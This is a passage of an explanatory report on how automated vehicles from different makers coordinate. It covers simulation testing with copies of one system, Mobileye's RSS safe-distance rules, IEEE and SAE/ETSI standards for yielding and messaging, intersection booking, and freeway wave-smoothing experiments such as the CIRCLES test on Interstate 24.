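| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolls slowly past a stop sign | 33 |
| Finds no new path when something slow moves into its way | 19 |
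| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Borrows the oncoming lane unsafely | 9 |
| Stops on the line, then sets off on a red light | 5 |
| Overtakes at a junction when it should yield | 2 |
| Finds no route to a reachable destination | 2 |

Forty of the cases are stop-sign, red-light and routing faults, which could occur on an empty road. The other 83 are collisions, and the 19 of these that involve slow-moving obstacles resemble Talos's encounters with Skynet and Ben.

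One collision resulted from the combined actions of three cars. Car A pulled into the oncoming lane to pass car B, which had stopped. Car C then approached in that lane with the right of way, so A yielded and stopped on the centre line. C's software now treated A as a fixed obstacle. C tried to go around A on the other side, but B was in the way, so C stopped on the line too. Because C was no longer moving, A continued back into its own lane and hit B, which was by then travelling at 10 metres per second.

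A had stopped to let C through, and C had stopped because it was stuck. The copies treated each stop as a reason to move, as Talos had done with Odin and Ben. The crash happened even though the copies ran identical software and had perfect knowledge of position and speed.

For comparison, Huai and colleagues ran one copy of Apollo, also for 240 hours, among scripted vehicles that kept a constant speed and ignored traffic rules. This produced 1,109 scenes with collisions, but none exposed a fault in Apollo. In 1,097 of them, a scripted vehicle hit the Apollo car from behind. In the other 12, the scripted vehicle broke a traffic rule that Apollo reasonably expected it to follow.

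This large contrast overstates the benefit of using copies. The scripted scenes were random, while DoppelTest's search improved its scenes as it ran. The scripted vehicles were also extremely crude. Huai and colleagues argue that existing tools have similar abilities, but they did not run them. A guided search with scripted vehicles that brake and obey signs might have found some of the same faults.

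### Searching for interactions instead of crashes

DoppelTest rewards violations, so it can keep finding the same fault. Cavaleri and colleagues designed their program, EVITA, to look for many different interactions instead. EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something nearby, such as another car or a traffic light, probably explains the change.

They also tested FrenetiX, an open-source planner that calculates a new path every tenth of a second whether or not it needs one. To tell real changes from routine ones, EVITA compares the old and new plans at each future moment they both cover and adds up the distances between the planned positions. If the total passes a threshold and another car is close enough to explain the change, EVITA records an interaction. It then sorts the interaction by how the plan changed, such as whether the planned position moved further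 left or further back. Its genetic algorithm favours scenes with many interactions, scenes unlike earlier ones, and scenes with few cars.

Cavaleri and colleagues ran EVITA and DoppelTest ten times each on copies of FrenetiX, on five stretches of highway and suburban road. They classified collisions by the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle, and EVITA found more kinds than DoppelTest on every road. On copies of Apollo, on the same Sunnyvale street as before, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. Most collisions happened at a relative speed of about 10 or 20 kilometres per hour, and Cavaleri and colleagues attribute them to failed overtaking.

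They take the results as confirmation that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX runs fit that claim well, but the Apollo runs fit it less well, because DoppelTest triggered slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA there and still found far fewer kinds of collision. The results also show that a few cars are enough to cause a collision. On the FrenetiX roads, most of EVITA's scenes had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight.

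Neither program tests the situation in Austin, because each run uses copies of a single system. Cavaleri and colleagues had both Apollo and FrenetiX, and wrote software to convert maps and recordings between their formats, but did not put the two in the same scene. A Waymo and a Zoox may lack the shared assumptions that copies have about what a stop means or how large a gap to leave.

The difference also affects how to interpret a crash. Huai and colleagues reason that if every car runs the same software, any collision between them must reveal a fault in it. With two companies, each system might drive safely among its own copies and still collide with the other, because one treats creeping forward as a claim to the road and the other as hesitation. Neither company would find the problem by testing only its own cars, and neither system would necessarily have a bug.

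Both programs would also fail to detect a standstill in which two cars wait for each other until time runs out. DoppelTest checks for collisions, missed signals and stop signs, and failures to produce a route. EVITA's evaluation counts collisions and traffic violations, including speeding. A test for robotaxis would therefore need to count lost time as a failure too.

Companies could probably run such a test without revealing their code. DoppelTest passes only positions, headings and speeds between copies, and two rival systems could exchange the same data through a shared simulator. The companies would still have to agree on a map, which scenes to run, and who should change their software when both cars had followed the law.

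## Written standards for yielding and messages between cars

Rival carmakers can agree in advance on written rules for how their cars will treat each other. Some rules state what a car may assume about nearby cars and how it must respond to them, which requires no radio. Others define messages that cars can use to announce or negotiate their plans.

### Five rules from Mobileye

One widely discussed set of rules comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others.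 It gives mathematical form to the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people, through five rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in on another car recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The third rule matters most for yielding because it can prevent a crash when one car is mistaken about who has priority, if the other has time to react. Suppose a car has a green light, but another car is stuck in the intersection after its own light has turned red. The first car has priority, but it must still brake if it has room to stop. The same applies when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red signal, but if the car is already too close to stop, RSS does not hold it responsible.

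### The safe following distance

RSS turns the first rule into a formula based on a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes more gently than the car in front. The safe distance *d* is how far the rear car travels before it stops, minus how far the front car travels:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

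If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| *u* | speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | hardest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 3 m/s² |
| *b* | gentlest braking of the rear car after it responds | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

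In the example, the rear car covers 7.9 metres while it responds, reaches 16.5 m/s, and needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is 27.8 metres. If the maker assumes the rear car will brake at 3 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance rises to 39.2 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking at *b* or harder within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a computer-checked proof for cars driving one behind another.

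A car applies the RSS rules to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit that results. This works because RSS does not require a car to respond when another comes up fast behind it. If it had to speed up in that case, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time whenever the car ahead braked.

Two makers can both follow RSS but choose different values, and so differ on whether a gap is safe. Suppose a car changes lanes 28 metres ahead of another, both at 15 m/s. The front car's maker assumes that following cars brake at 4 m/s² or more, and so considers the gap safe. The rear car's maker guarantees only 3 m/s², and so considers the gap 11 metres too short. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes only as hard as its own rule requires, the rear car hits the front car at about 8 m/s. In practice the rear car would probably brake harder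 than that. In most lane changes the front car would not brake at all, and the rear car would just slow down to restore its gap, though its software would class the lane change as reckless.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. More cautious values require longer gaps between cars. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example grows to 41.9 metres, and they argue that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. Brakes and tyres limit the choice, but within those limits it is more important for makers to use the same value than to choose a particular one.

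### Safe but stuck

RSS also covers cars that meet head-on. Both must brake after their response time, and the car going against the direction of the lane must brake harder. Once they have stopped, each may stay where it is or reverse, but may not drive forward. The rules do not specify which one should reverse, so two cars could comply fully and still end up in a standoff like the one in Austin.

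At junctions, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses traffic signs and lights to determine which road has priority. If neither road has priority and both cars can still stop in time, both must brake once the situation becomes dangerous. In a car park without lanes, the software works out the arcs that each car could follow while braking. If the arcs could meet, the cars brake, and once both have stopped, either may drive away from the other. In each case, the proof guarantees that cars that follow the rules will not collide, but not that they will make progress.

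### What IEEE 2846 fixes and what it leaves open

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that a maker must consider. It does not require RSS or any other particular model. In slides from that January, IEEE (2022) set out seven driving scenarios. For a car following another, the maker must consider that the car in front may brake, up to some maximum. For a car between two others, the maker must also consider the hardest acceleration, gentlest braking and longest response time of the car behind. At an intersection, the maker must consider that other road users may ignore their duty to yield or may give up their right of way.

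These are largely the quantities in the RSS formula, but the standard gives the limits only as symbols, and the maker chooses the numbers. The working group's review of 30 documents found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A maker that assumes the average will sometimes underestimate a pedestrian's speed, but assuming the maximum would make its cars drive very slowly past pedestrians.

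The working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*) lists a 2024 follow-up, IEEE 3321, with guidance on how to choose and check values. It is a recommended practice and does not prescribe the values either. The 2022 standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, so it would not have addressed the main causes of the 2007 crash between Talos and Skynet.

The IEEE slides cite two braking figures set by regulators and describe them as the only such assumptions in regulation at the time. The United Nations (UN) regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. Germany lets manufacturers assume that cars ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² for the car ahead in the RSS example increases the safe distance from 27.8 to 30.7 metres.

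The UN regulation also sets a minimum gap directly, as a time that grows with speed and reaches 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 15 m/s the minimum gap is about 23 metres, which is less than any of the RSS figures above. The regulation applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. Governments have since drafted a wider UN regulation on automated driving. It relies mainly on each maker's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, so the maker again chooses many of the values.

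### From sharing status to giving instructions

Cars with radios could exchange information they would otherwise have to assume. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2025), published by SAE, an engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, defines four classes of such cooperation.

| Class | What the sender transmits | Example |
|---|---|---|
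| A: status-sharing | its current state or an event | position and speed, or a closed lane |
| B: intent-sharing | what it plans to do | the path it will take over the next few seconds |
| C: agreement-seeking | a proposal that others can accept or refuse | a request for a gap to merge into |
| D: prescriptive | an instruction | a police car clearing a lane |

Status messages alone would not have prevented the near misses between Talos and Odin or Ben, because Talos had information about the other car's speed but not about what it was going to do.

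The fourth class gives less control than its name suggests. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, studied all four classes in a 2024 report. Under the report's approach, senders of instructions would need special permission from an authority, but the receiving car would still check each message and could reject it. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a highway merge in which roadside equipment gives the instructions while the cars exchange class A or C messages with each other.

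Two related services define how cars negotiate a manoeuvre. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) sets out the American one, and ETSI is developing a European counterpart. In the basic version that ETSI describes, each car regularly broadcasts the path it plans to drive. If two paths conflict, traffic law determines which car has precedence, and the other must change its plan. That car can also broadcast a desired path. The car with precedence may then make room, and it signals consent by broadcasting its changed path. If the conflict persists, both cars must fall back on a safe action, usually slowing down.

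A car can use the messages to give up its precedence, but they do not create precedence where the law provides none. When two cars meet between parked cars, it may be that neither has to change its plan. Each could ask the other for room and then slow down, which would leave them in the same position as under RSS.

ETSI expects some conflicts to persist because makers use different safety margins. A car joining a highway may accept a time to collision of less than a second, while the car already on the highway requires a longer one. The joining car then detects no conflict to adjust for. This is the same mismatch as between the two RSS makers, except that the car on the highway can now receive the other car's plan early and slow down sooner.

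An optional extension adds a number between −1 and 1 to each path to express how much the car would gain from cooperating or how much inconvenience it would accept. ETSI gives no standard formula for this number because gain and inconvenience are subjective. One maker's 0.4 could therefore stand for more inconvenience than another's 0.6, and a maker could get its way more often by exaggerating.

### One lane change, message by message

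In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) built a full version of the negotiation on SAE and ETSI principles and tested it in simulation. Suppose car A plans to move into the next lane, but car B is approaching in that lane and leaves too little room.

| Step | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intent | Both cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. A compares them and finds that it could change lanes if B made room. |
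| 2 | Request | A asks B for room, with a start time and an expected finish time, and repeats the message every 0.1 seconds. |
| 3 | Response | B accepts and repeats its answer every 0.1 seconds. To refuse, it keeps its plan and sends its next ordinary message. |
| 4 | Confirmation | A confirms that the manoeuvre is under way. |
| 5 | Status | B acknowledges and starts to make room. |

If the negotiation does not succeed within half a second, it lapses. Otherwise B brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed. A keeps checking the gap and changes lanes only when the gap is large enough. The manoeuvre lasts at most 8 seconds, after which both cars return to broadcasting their intentions.

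A stays safe even if B accepts and then fails to slow down, because the gap never opens and A stays in its lane. The gap also opens slowly, and after five seconds B is 9 metres further back than if it had kept its speed. The safety margins of the two RSS makers above differed by 11 metres, so a difference like that could cancel the whole benefit of the manoeuvre.

The standards do not specify which car A should ask. Earlier studies usually assumed the nearest car behind in the target lane. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let A ask cars further back if the nearest could not help. On a simulated highway, this clearly raised the number of successful lane changes. The second car was involved in 20 to 30% of the negotiations, but the third in only about 0.5%, because a gap that far back rarely reached A within the five seconds the cars planned ahead.

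In this simulation, all the cars used a single implementation of the protocol. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, tested real vehicles on a proving ground. Their prototype could drive itself on highways with a person ready to take over. When a second car announced a planned cut-in, the prototype slowed down and let it merge. This shows that the messages work between real vehicles. A harder test would pair cars from two makers that had each interpreted the standard independently.

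### Booking space at an intersection

At a busy intersection, many cars would have to negotiate at once. In 2004 Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed a central booking system instead. A computer at the intersection divides the crossing area into small tiles. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and route. The computer simulates the car's path and checks whether any tile on it is already reserved for another car at the same moment. It grants the reservation if all the tiles are free. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another.

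The computer considers requests in the order it receives them. This single queue avoids the disputes about who arrived first that can occur at a four-way stop, but every car has to use it.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the delay at the intersection was two to three hundred times smaller than with traffic lights, and close to what an overpass would achieve. An improvement this large is plausible because a traffic light stops whole streams of cars even when some of them have room to cross. But the simulations assumed that every car was automated and kept to its booking, so they show what is possible in ideal conditions.

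Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing*, note that most studies assume exactly known positions and perfect radio links. In their system, the computer at the intersection treats each car's position as a spread of likely places and plans paths that keep the probability of two cars coming too close below a set limit. When the radio channel is too crowded for every car to report, the cars in the most urgent situations report first. In simulation, the system substantially reduced collision risk and was about as efficient as leading alternatives.

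### Roadside referees and plain language

*MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a roadside server that also handles conflicts on highways. Each car sends a plan, such as "move to the rightmost lane", and waits for the server to approve, revise or reject it. An AI model that interprets images and text makes the decision, and a conventional program then blocks any plan that would bring cars too close together. Emergency vehicles have priority, followed by the car with the earlier request. If two requests have the same timestamp, the vehicles' ID numbers break the tie.

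The test used two simulated cars on an empty four-lane highway, with ten runs for each method and scenario.

| Average time to finish | Roadside server | First come, first served | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car crosses to the far lane | 29.1 s | 40.2 s | 38.6 s |
| The cars want to move in opposite directions | 39.5 s | 46.1 s | 44.7 s |
| One car must reach an exit | 39.6 s | 42.0 s | 40.7 s |

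The advantage is clear only in the first scenario, where one car keeps its lane. In the second, which has the most direct conflict, the cars came too close equally often under all the methods. In the third, the differences in time are within the noise. First come, first served did no better than driving without messages, but the version tested could not revise a plan. Tests with two cars on an empty highway are also weak evidence of how the methods would perform at a crowded intersection.

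Mondal and colleagues estimate that an approval takes about a third of a second and a revised plan takes 0.7 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 20 metres in 0.7 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a planned lane change but too long for avoiding a sudden collision.

The priority rule also gives cars a reason to send requests before they need to. Booked airspace for delivery drones raises a similar problem.

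Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* that cars should exchange ordinary sentences, because different makers' data are often incompatible. One car may describe its surroundings as boxes around objects and another as a grid of occupied cells. Even two AI models with the same design can produce subtly incompatible data if they were trained on slightly different examples, and the software keeps running, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. A sentence such as "I am slowing down because there is an unsteady cyclist on the right" takes up about a hundred bytes, and any car with a suitable language model can interpret it.

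Sentences are good for giving reasons but less exact than a planned path. "I am letting you through" does not specify how large a gap will open or when.

### Few radios and less spectrum

Messages between cars help on the road only once enough cars carry compatible radios. In early 2017 the US traffic safety agency NHTSA proposed to require vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radios in all new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023, so fitting them remains voluntary.

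In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission, which manages the US airwaves, set aside 75 megahertz of radio spectrum for traffic safety. In 2020 it reassigned 45 of them to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. For the remaining 30, it chose a technology based on mobile phone standards over the older one based on Wi-Fi. The commission issued final rules for the newer technology in 2024. By then Volkswagen had begun fitting the Wi-Fi type of radio to some of its European cars. The two kinds of radio cannot communicate directly, so a shared message format would not be enough to let cars with different kinds exchange messages.

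### Objections to relying on messages

The most immediate objection to relying on messages between cars is that too few cars have compatible radios. If one car in ten has one and cars meet at random, only one meeting in a hundred is between two equipped cars. ETSI expects traffic to stay mixed for a long time, and suggests that equipped cars report the unequipped ones they can see. These reports tell other equipped cars more about the traffic around them, but an unequipped car still cannot use messages to agree on who yields.

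Robotaxis are a partial exception because a few companies own all of them. If Waymo, Zoox and Tesla fitted the same system in Austin, it would cover every meeting between their cars there. The companies could do this without waiting for private drivers to adopt the system or for a law to require it.

A second objection is that messages can be false. An attacker could pretend to be another car and request a gap, or report an obstacle that does not exist. Digital signatures can show that a message comes from an authorised radio, but not that its contents are true. ETSI would therefore have cars check messages for plausibility and report senders that misbehave. Messages can also be wrong by accident. If a car's estimate of its own position is off by a few metres, its planned path may appear in the wrong lane.

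To protect privacy, cars change their radio identity from time to time, which makes them harder to track. If a car does this during a lane change, the car it is coordinating with may no longer recognise it. ETSI suggests that cars keep the same identity until the manoeuvre is over.

The usual reply to both objections is that a car should use messages only to supplement its own sensors. SAE says its classes do not imply that automated cars must cooperate to drive safely. The lane change above fits this approach, since a false acceptance delays A but does not lead it into a gap that isn't there. The approach fits a dense reservation intersection less well, because cars there cross close behind one another, and by the time a sensor shows that another car has broken its booking, it may be too late to stop.

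Liability is less settled. Suppose B slows down to let A in, and a third car hits B from behind. Under RSS, the third car is clearly at fault, because it should have kept enough distance for much harder braking than 2 m/s². It is less clear who is to blame if a car follows an instruction from a roadside server and crashes. ETSI would leave the receiving car responsible for deciding whether to accept a request, but treats manufacturers' duties after they sell a driverless car as an open question.

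Good records would at least help to establish what happened. Mondal and colleagues propose that the server store every request, the plan it approved and the reason, so that investigators could replay the decision.

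## A few automated cars among many human drivers on a freeway

Freeway drivers coordinate mostly by reacting to the car in front, which can cause a jam even when nothing blocks the road. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. *An accident?* (2008), a news release from the Institute of Physics, describes how traffic flowed freely at first, until small changes in speed built up and cars briefly stopped. The jam travelled backwards around the ring because cars left its front while others joined its back.

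Each car had only about 10 metres of track, including its own length. In traffic this dense, a driver who reacts a moment late to a slowing car has to brake harder than that car did, and the next driver has to brake harder still. All 22 drivers wanted to keep moving, but their reactions slowed one another down.

### How a small dip in speed grows

Suppose a car briefly slows by 1 m/s, and every car behind it slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead. The twentieth car behind it then slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 m/s. If the factor is 0.95 instead, that car slows by 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 m/s. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if they grow.

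In a line of different cars, the factors multiply. One car with a factor of 0.5 would cancel the growth from about seven cars with a factor of 1.1, which is why a few automated cars might smooth traffic among many human drivers. But if only one car in 50 helped, it would have to absorb 99% of the dip to make up for the other 49. This calculation is simplified, because a car's factor depends on how quickly the speed changes, and a dip stops growing once cars have come to a standstill.

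### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with one car whose speed a computer could control. This was a small case of mixed autonomy, in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. The 260-metre ring held 21 or 22 cars. The researchers told the human drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. Stop-and-go waves formed in every run.

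A car that travels steadily at the average speed of traffic gets as far as one that keeps speeding up and braking. A program called FollowerStopper therefore held the controlled car at a target speed that the researchers chose, and slowed it only when the gap ahead became short. If the car was closing in on the one ahead, the program started slowing it at a larger gap.

| Gap when not closing in | Gap when closing in at 3 m/s | Speed the program commands |
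|---|---|---|
| over 6 m | over 15 m | the target speed |
| 5.25 to 6 m | 9.75 to 15 m | between the target speed and the speed of the car ahead |
| 4.5 to 5.25 m | 7.5 to 9.75 m | between the speed of the car ahead and zero |
| under 4.5 m | under 7.5 m | zero |

The wave weakened when the controlled car's target speed was 6.5 m/s and almost vanished at 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, the car was faster than the traffic around it and had to brake, so a wave came back. Waves also returned after the researchers switched the program off.

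In a second run, a trained driver held a steady 16 mph (7.15 m/s) without automation. In a third, a program set its own target speed to the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. When the gap to the car ahead exceeded 7 metres, the program drove up to 1 m/s faster than that average to close it. The table compares the period after a wave had formed with the best period under control.

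| Control of the one car | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Heavy braking (per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Averaging program | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

FollowerStopper cut fuel use by 42.5% and nearly eliminated heavy braking. The averaging program cut fuel use by 28%, but it is arguably more relevant to real roads because nobody outside the car had to choose a speed. A second wave formed while the program was running, and it damped that one too. Fuel use under its control was still higher than at the start of the run, before any wave had formed (17.7 litres per 100 km).

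Each method had only one run, and the instruction to close gaps may have made waves more likely than they are in ordinary traffic. The ring also kept speeds low. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) calculate that on a ring with a radius of about 40 metres, cars must stay below 12 m/s (43 km/h) to keep the sideways force comfortable. With only one lane, nobody could cut in front of the controlled car.

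### Cruise control that amplifies waves

Many ordinary cars already have adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver sets, or a time gap behind a slower car ahead, while the driver steers. These systems could smooth traffic if they were string stable.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two makes, which they did not name. They drove each model behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and recorded more than 1,200 miles in all. They then fitted a formula to each system's behaviour, at both its shortest and its longest gap setting:

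acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − η − *hv*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*)

Here *s* is the gap, η the gap at standstill, *h* the time gap, *v* the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The car corrects its gap with strength *k*₁ and responds to a difference in speed with strength *k*₂. The full model also includes a sensor delay of up to a second. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

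If the delay is ignored, a line of such cars damps every small disturbance only if *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* is at least 2. The values that Gunter and colleagues fitted give totals between 0.3 and 0.9, and the delay makes stability harder to reach. A carmaker could raise the total with a longer time gap or a stronger response to speed differences. To reach 2 at its shortest gap, the full-size sedan in the test would need to respond about three and a half times as strongly. That could make the ride jerkier, while a longer gap gives other drivers more room to cut in.

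The researchers also tested a real line of cars, with seven of these sedans following a lead car at 50 mph, all at the shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last one fell below 25 mph, and its cruise control shut off and handed control back to the driver. The dip had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph, so it may underestimate how much dips grow along a line of cars.

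The cars in the line did not collide. Each system kept its own car safe, and the wave was a failure of coordination between them. The Mobileye formula for a safe following distance would not have prevented the wave, because it limits how close a car may come to the car ahead, not how much harder it may brake than that car.

The seven followers were identical, so the experiment did not directly show what happens when cars of different makes follow one another. The fitted formula suggests that mixing makes would not help. Under that formula, a car that misses the threshold amplifies every change of speed that is slow enough. All the tested cars missed the threshold, so any combination of them would amplify such changes too.

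Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and they caution that these systems might still do better, so the results don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse overall. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of a 2015 electric car, also found the car's system string unstable, but some disturbances still shrank along a line of moderate length. Makers may also have changed their systems since 2018.

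### Learning to smooth traffic

FollowerStopper needed a target speed accurate to within about half a metre per second. That speed is much harder to determine on a freeway, where cars join, leave and change lanes, and no car can sense traffic far ahead. Researchers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in simulation, and gradually learns to choose those that produce a higher numerical reward.

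A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built *Flow* (2017), a framework that connects traffic simulators to learning programs. They used it to train a controller that reproduced the ring result, and later extended the approach to simulated freeways and city streets. They left for future work the study of several cars learning at once, as self-play driving agents do.

Berkeley then joined several other universities in a project called CIRCLES, which aimed to reproduce the ring result on a real freeway. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's simulator. The team first recorded human driving on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and used 60 westbound trips, totalling 8.8 hours, for most of the training. The simulator replayed a recorded trip as the lead car. The controlled car followed it, and simulated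 human drivers, whose reactions made waves grow, followed the controlled car. The software therefore trained on realistic waves, but only in a single lane with no cars cutting in.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES team ran its main test from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. More than 150 hired drivers took turns driving 100 cars in the morning rush hour. The fleet included Toyota and Cadillac models, but 97 of the cars were Nissan Rogues.

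The control system had two levels. One was a server, the Speed Planner, which estimated traffic speeds along the road and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile phone network. It combined a commercial traffic feed, which averaged speeds across lanes, with reports that the test cars sent every second. The feed was about three minutes late, so the server first used it to predict current speeds. The target at each point was roughly the average speed over the next stretch of road, so a car approaching a jam would slow down early and gently. The server also told cars to slow down ahead of a fixed bottleneck.

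In 97 of the cars, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning then chose the settings of the factory cruise control. It received five inputs:

- the car's own speed
- the target speed from the server
- whether the car's sensors detected another car within about 80 metres ahead
- the current speed setting
- the current gap setting

The network did not receive the distance to the car ahead or that car's speed, because the team could not get these data from every car model. It output a new speed setting and one of three time gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds). A small computer entered these by sending the same electrical signals as the buttons on the steering wheel. The speed setting could be at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent speed.

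The reward at each moment in training had this form:

*r* = 1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*\*)² − *c*₃*E* − *c*₄*G*

The network lost reward for strong acceleration or braking (*a*), for straying from the target speed *v*\*, and for the average fuel use *E* of a group of cars. It also lost reward if the gap ahead became too short or too long (*G* = 1, otherwise 0). The penalty for long gaps discouraged a car from smoothing its own ride by falling far behind.

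The factory system still did the driving, which made the test much safer but limited what the network could achieve. If the Rogue's cruise control amplified waves as the 2018 models did, the network could compensate only indirectly, for example by lowering the speed setting early enough to open a gap before the wave arrived.

### What the cameras recorded

In ordinary freeway experiments, researchers know what their own cars did but little about the cars around them. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) notes that no site in the United States had been recording the precise path of every vehicle over several miles. The system it describes does this on four miles of Interstate 24 and was first used in the CIRCLES test. The system had 276 cameras on tall poles, and software joined the fragments of each vehicle's path from one group of cameras to the next.

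Lee and colleagues divided the morning's freeway traffic into boxes covering 200 metres and 10 seconds. They used speed, acceleration and slope to estimate the fuel that all the vehicles in each box used per metre travelled. The maps show waves moving backwards along the freeway, with higher fuel use inside them. The test cars did not smooth out all the waves, and the team had not expected so few cars to do so.

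Some observations suggested a smaller effect. At about 7:00 on 16 November, a wave weakened as it met two cars with their controllers on. It grew again as it passed through four cars with their controllers off, then weakened when it reached several with controllers on. At about 8:25 that morning, a large patch of high fuel use coincided with a cluster of cars whose controllers were all off. Controllers were on 38% of the time that day and 78% of the time the next day. No such cluster or comparably large patch appeared on the second day.

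The 7:00 wave is the more persuasive of these observations, because it met active and inactive cars within a short time and distance. But it is one wave, picked from a large amount of data. The comparison between the two days is weaker, because traffic varies from day to day. Drivers may also have tended to switch their controllers off in heavy traffic, in which case fuel use would be high around inactive cars even if the controllers did nothing. Switching the controllers on and off at random times over many days would be a much better test.

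Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied a smaller part of the same experiment. They report that one car, driving differently in one of four lanes, reduced both fluctuations in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. Its controller used explicit formulas written by people, so the result is stronger evidence for wave smoothing in general than for the learned controller.

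According to the project's page on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, reducing such waves could save at least 10% of energy. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports notable fuel savings when only a small share of cars use a controller developed from recorded Interstate 24 trips. The first results from the 100-car test, however, are maps and individual episodes, and do not include a figure for the fuel saved across all traffic.

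### Drivers who cut in

A car that smooths traffic waves has to leave a gap at times, and other drivers can move into it. Suppose a controlled car travels at 25 m/s with a two-second gap, which is 50 metres. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of the gap, 22.5 metres remain between it and the controlled car. To restore its gap, the controlled car has to drop back 27.5 metres, which delays it by 1.1 seconds. Ten such cut-ins delay it by only 11 seconds, but each time it slows down, the drop in speed spreads to the drivers behind.

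Stern and colleagues identify the central difficulty on roads with several lanes as large gaps encouraging lane changes, which can start stop-and-go waves. They also point out that a car changing lanes leaves a gap in its old lane, which can damp a wave there. The net effect is therefore hard to predict from experiments on a single-lane ring road.

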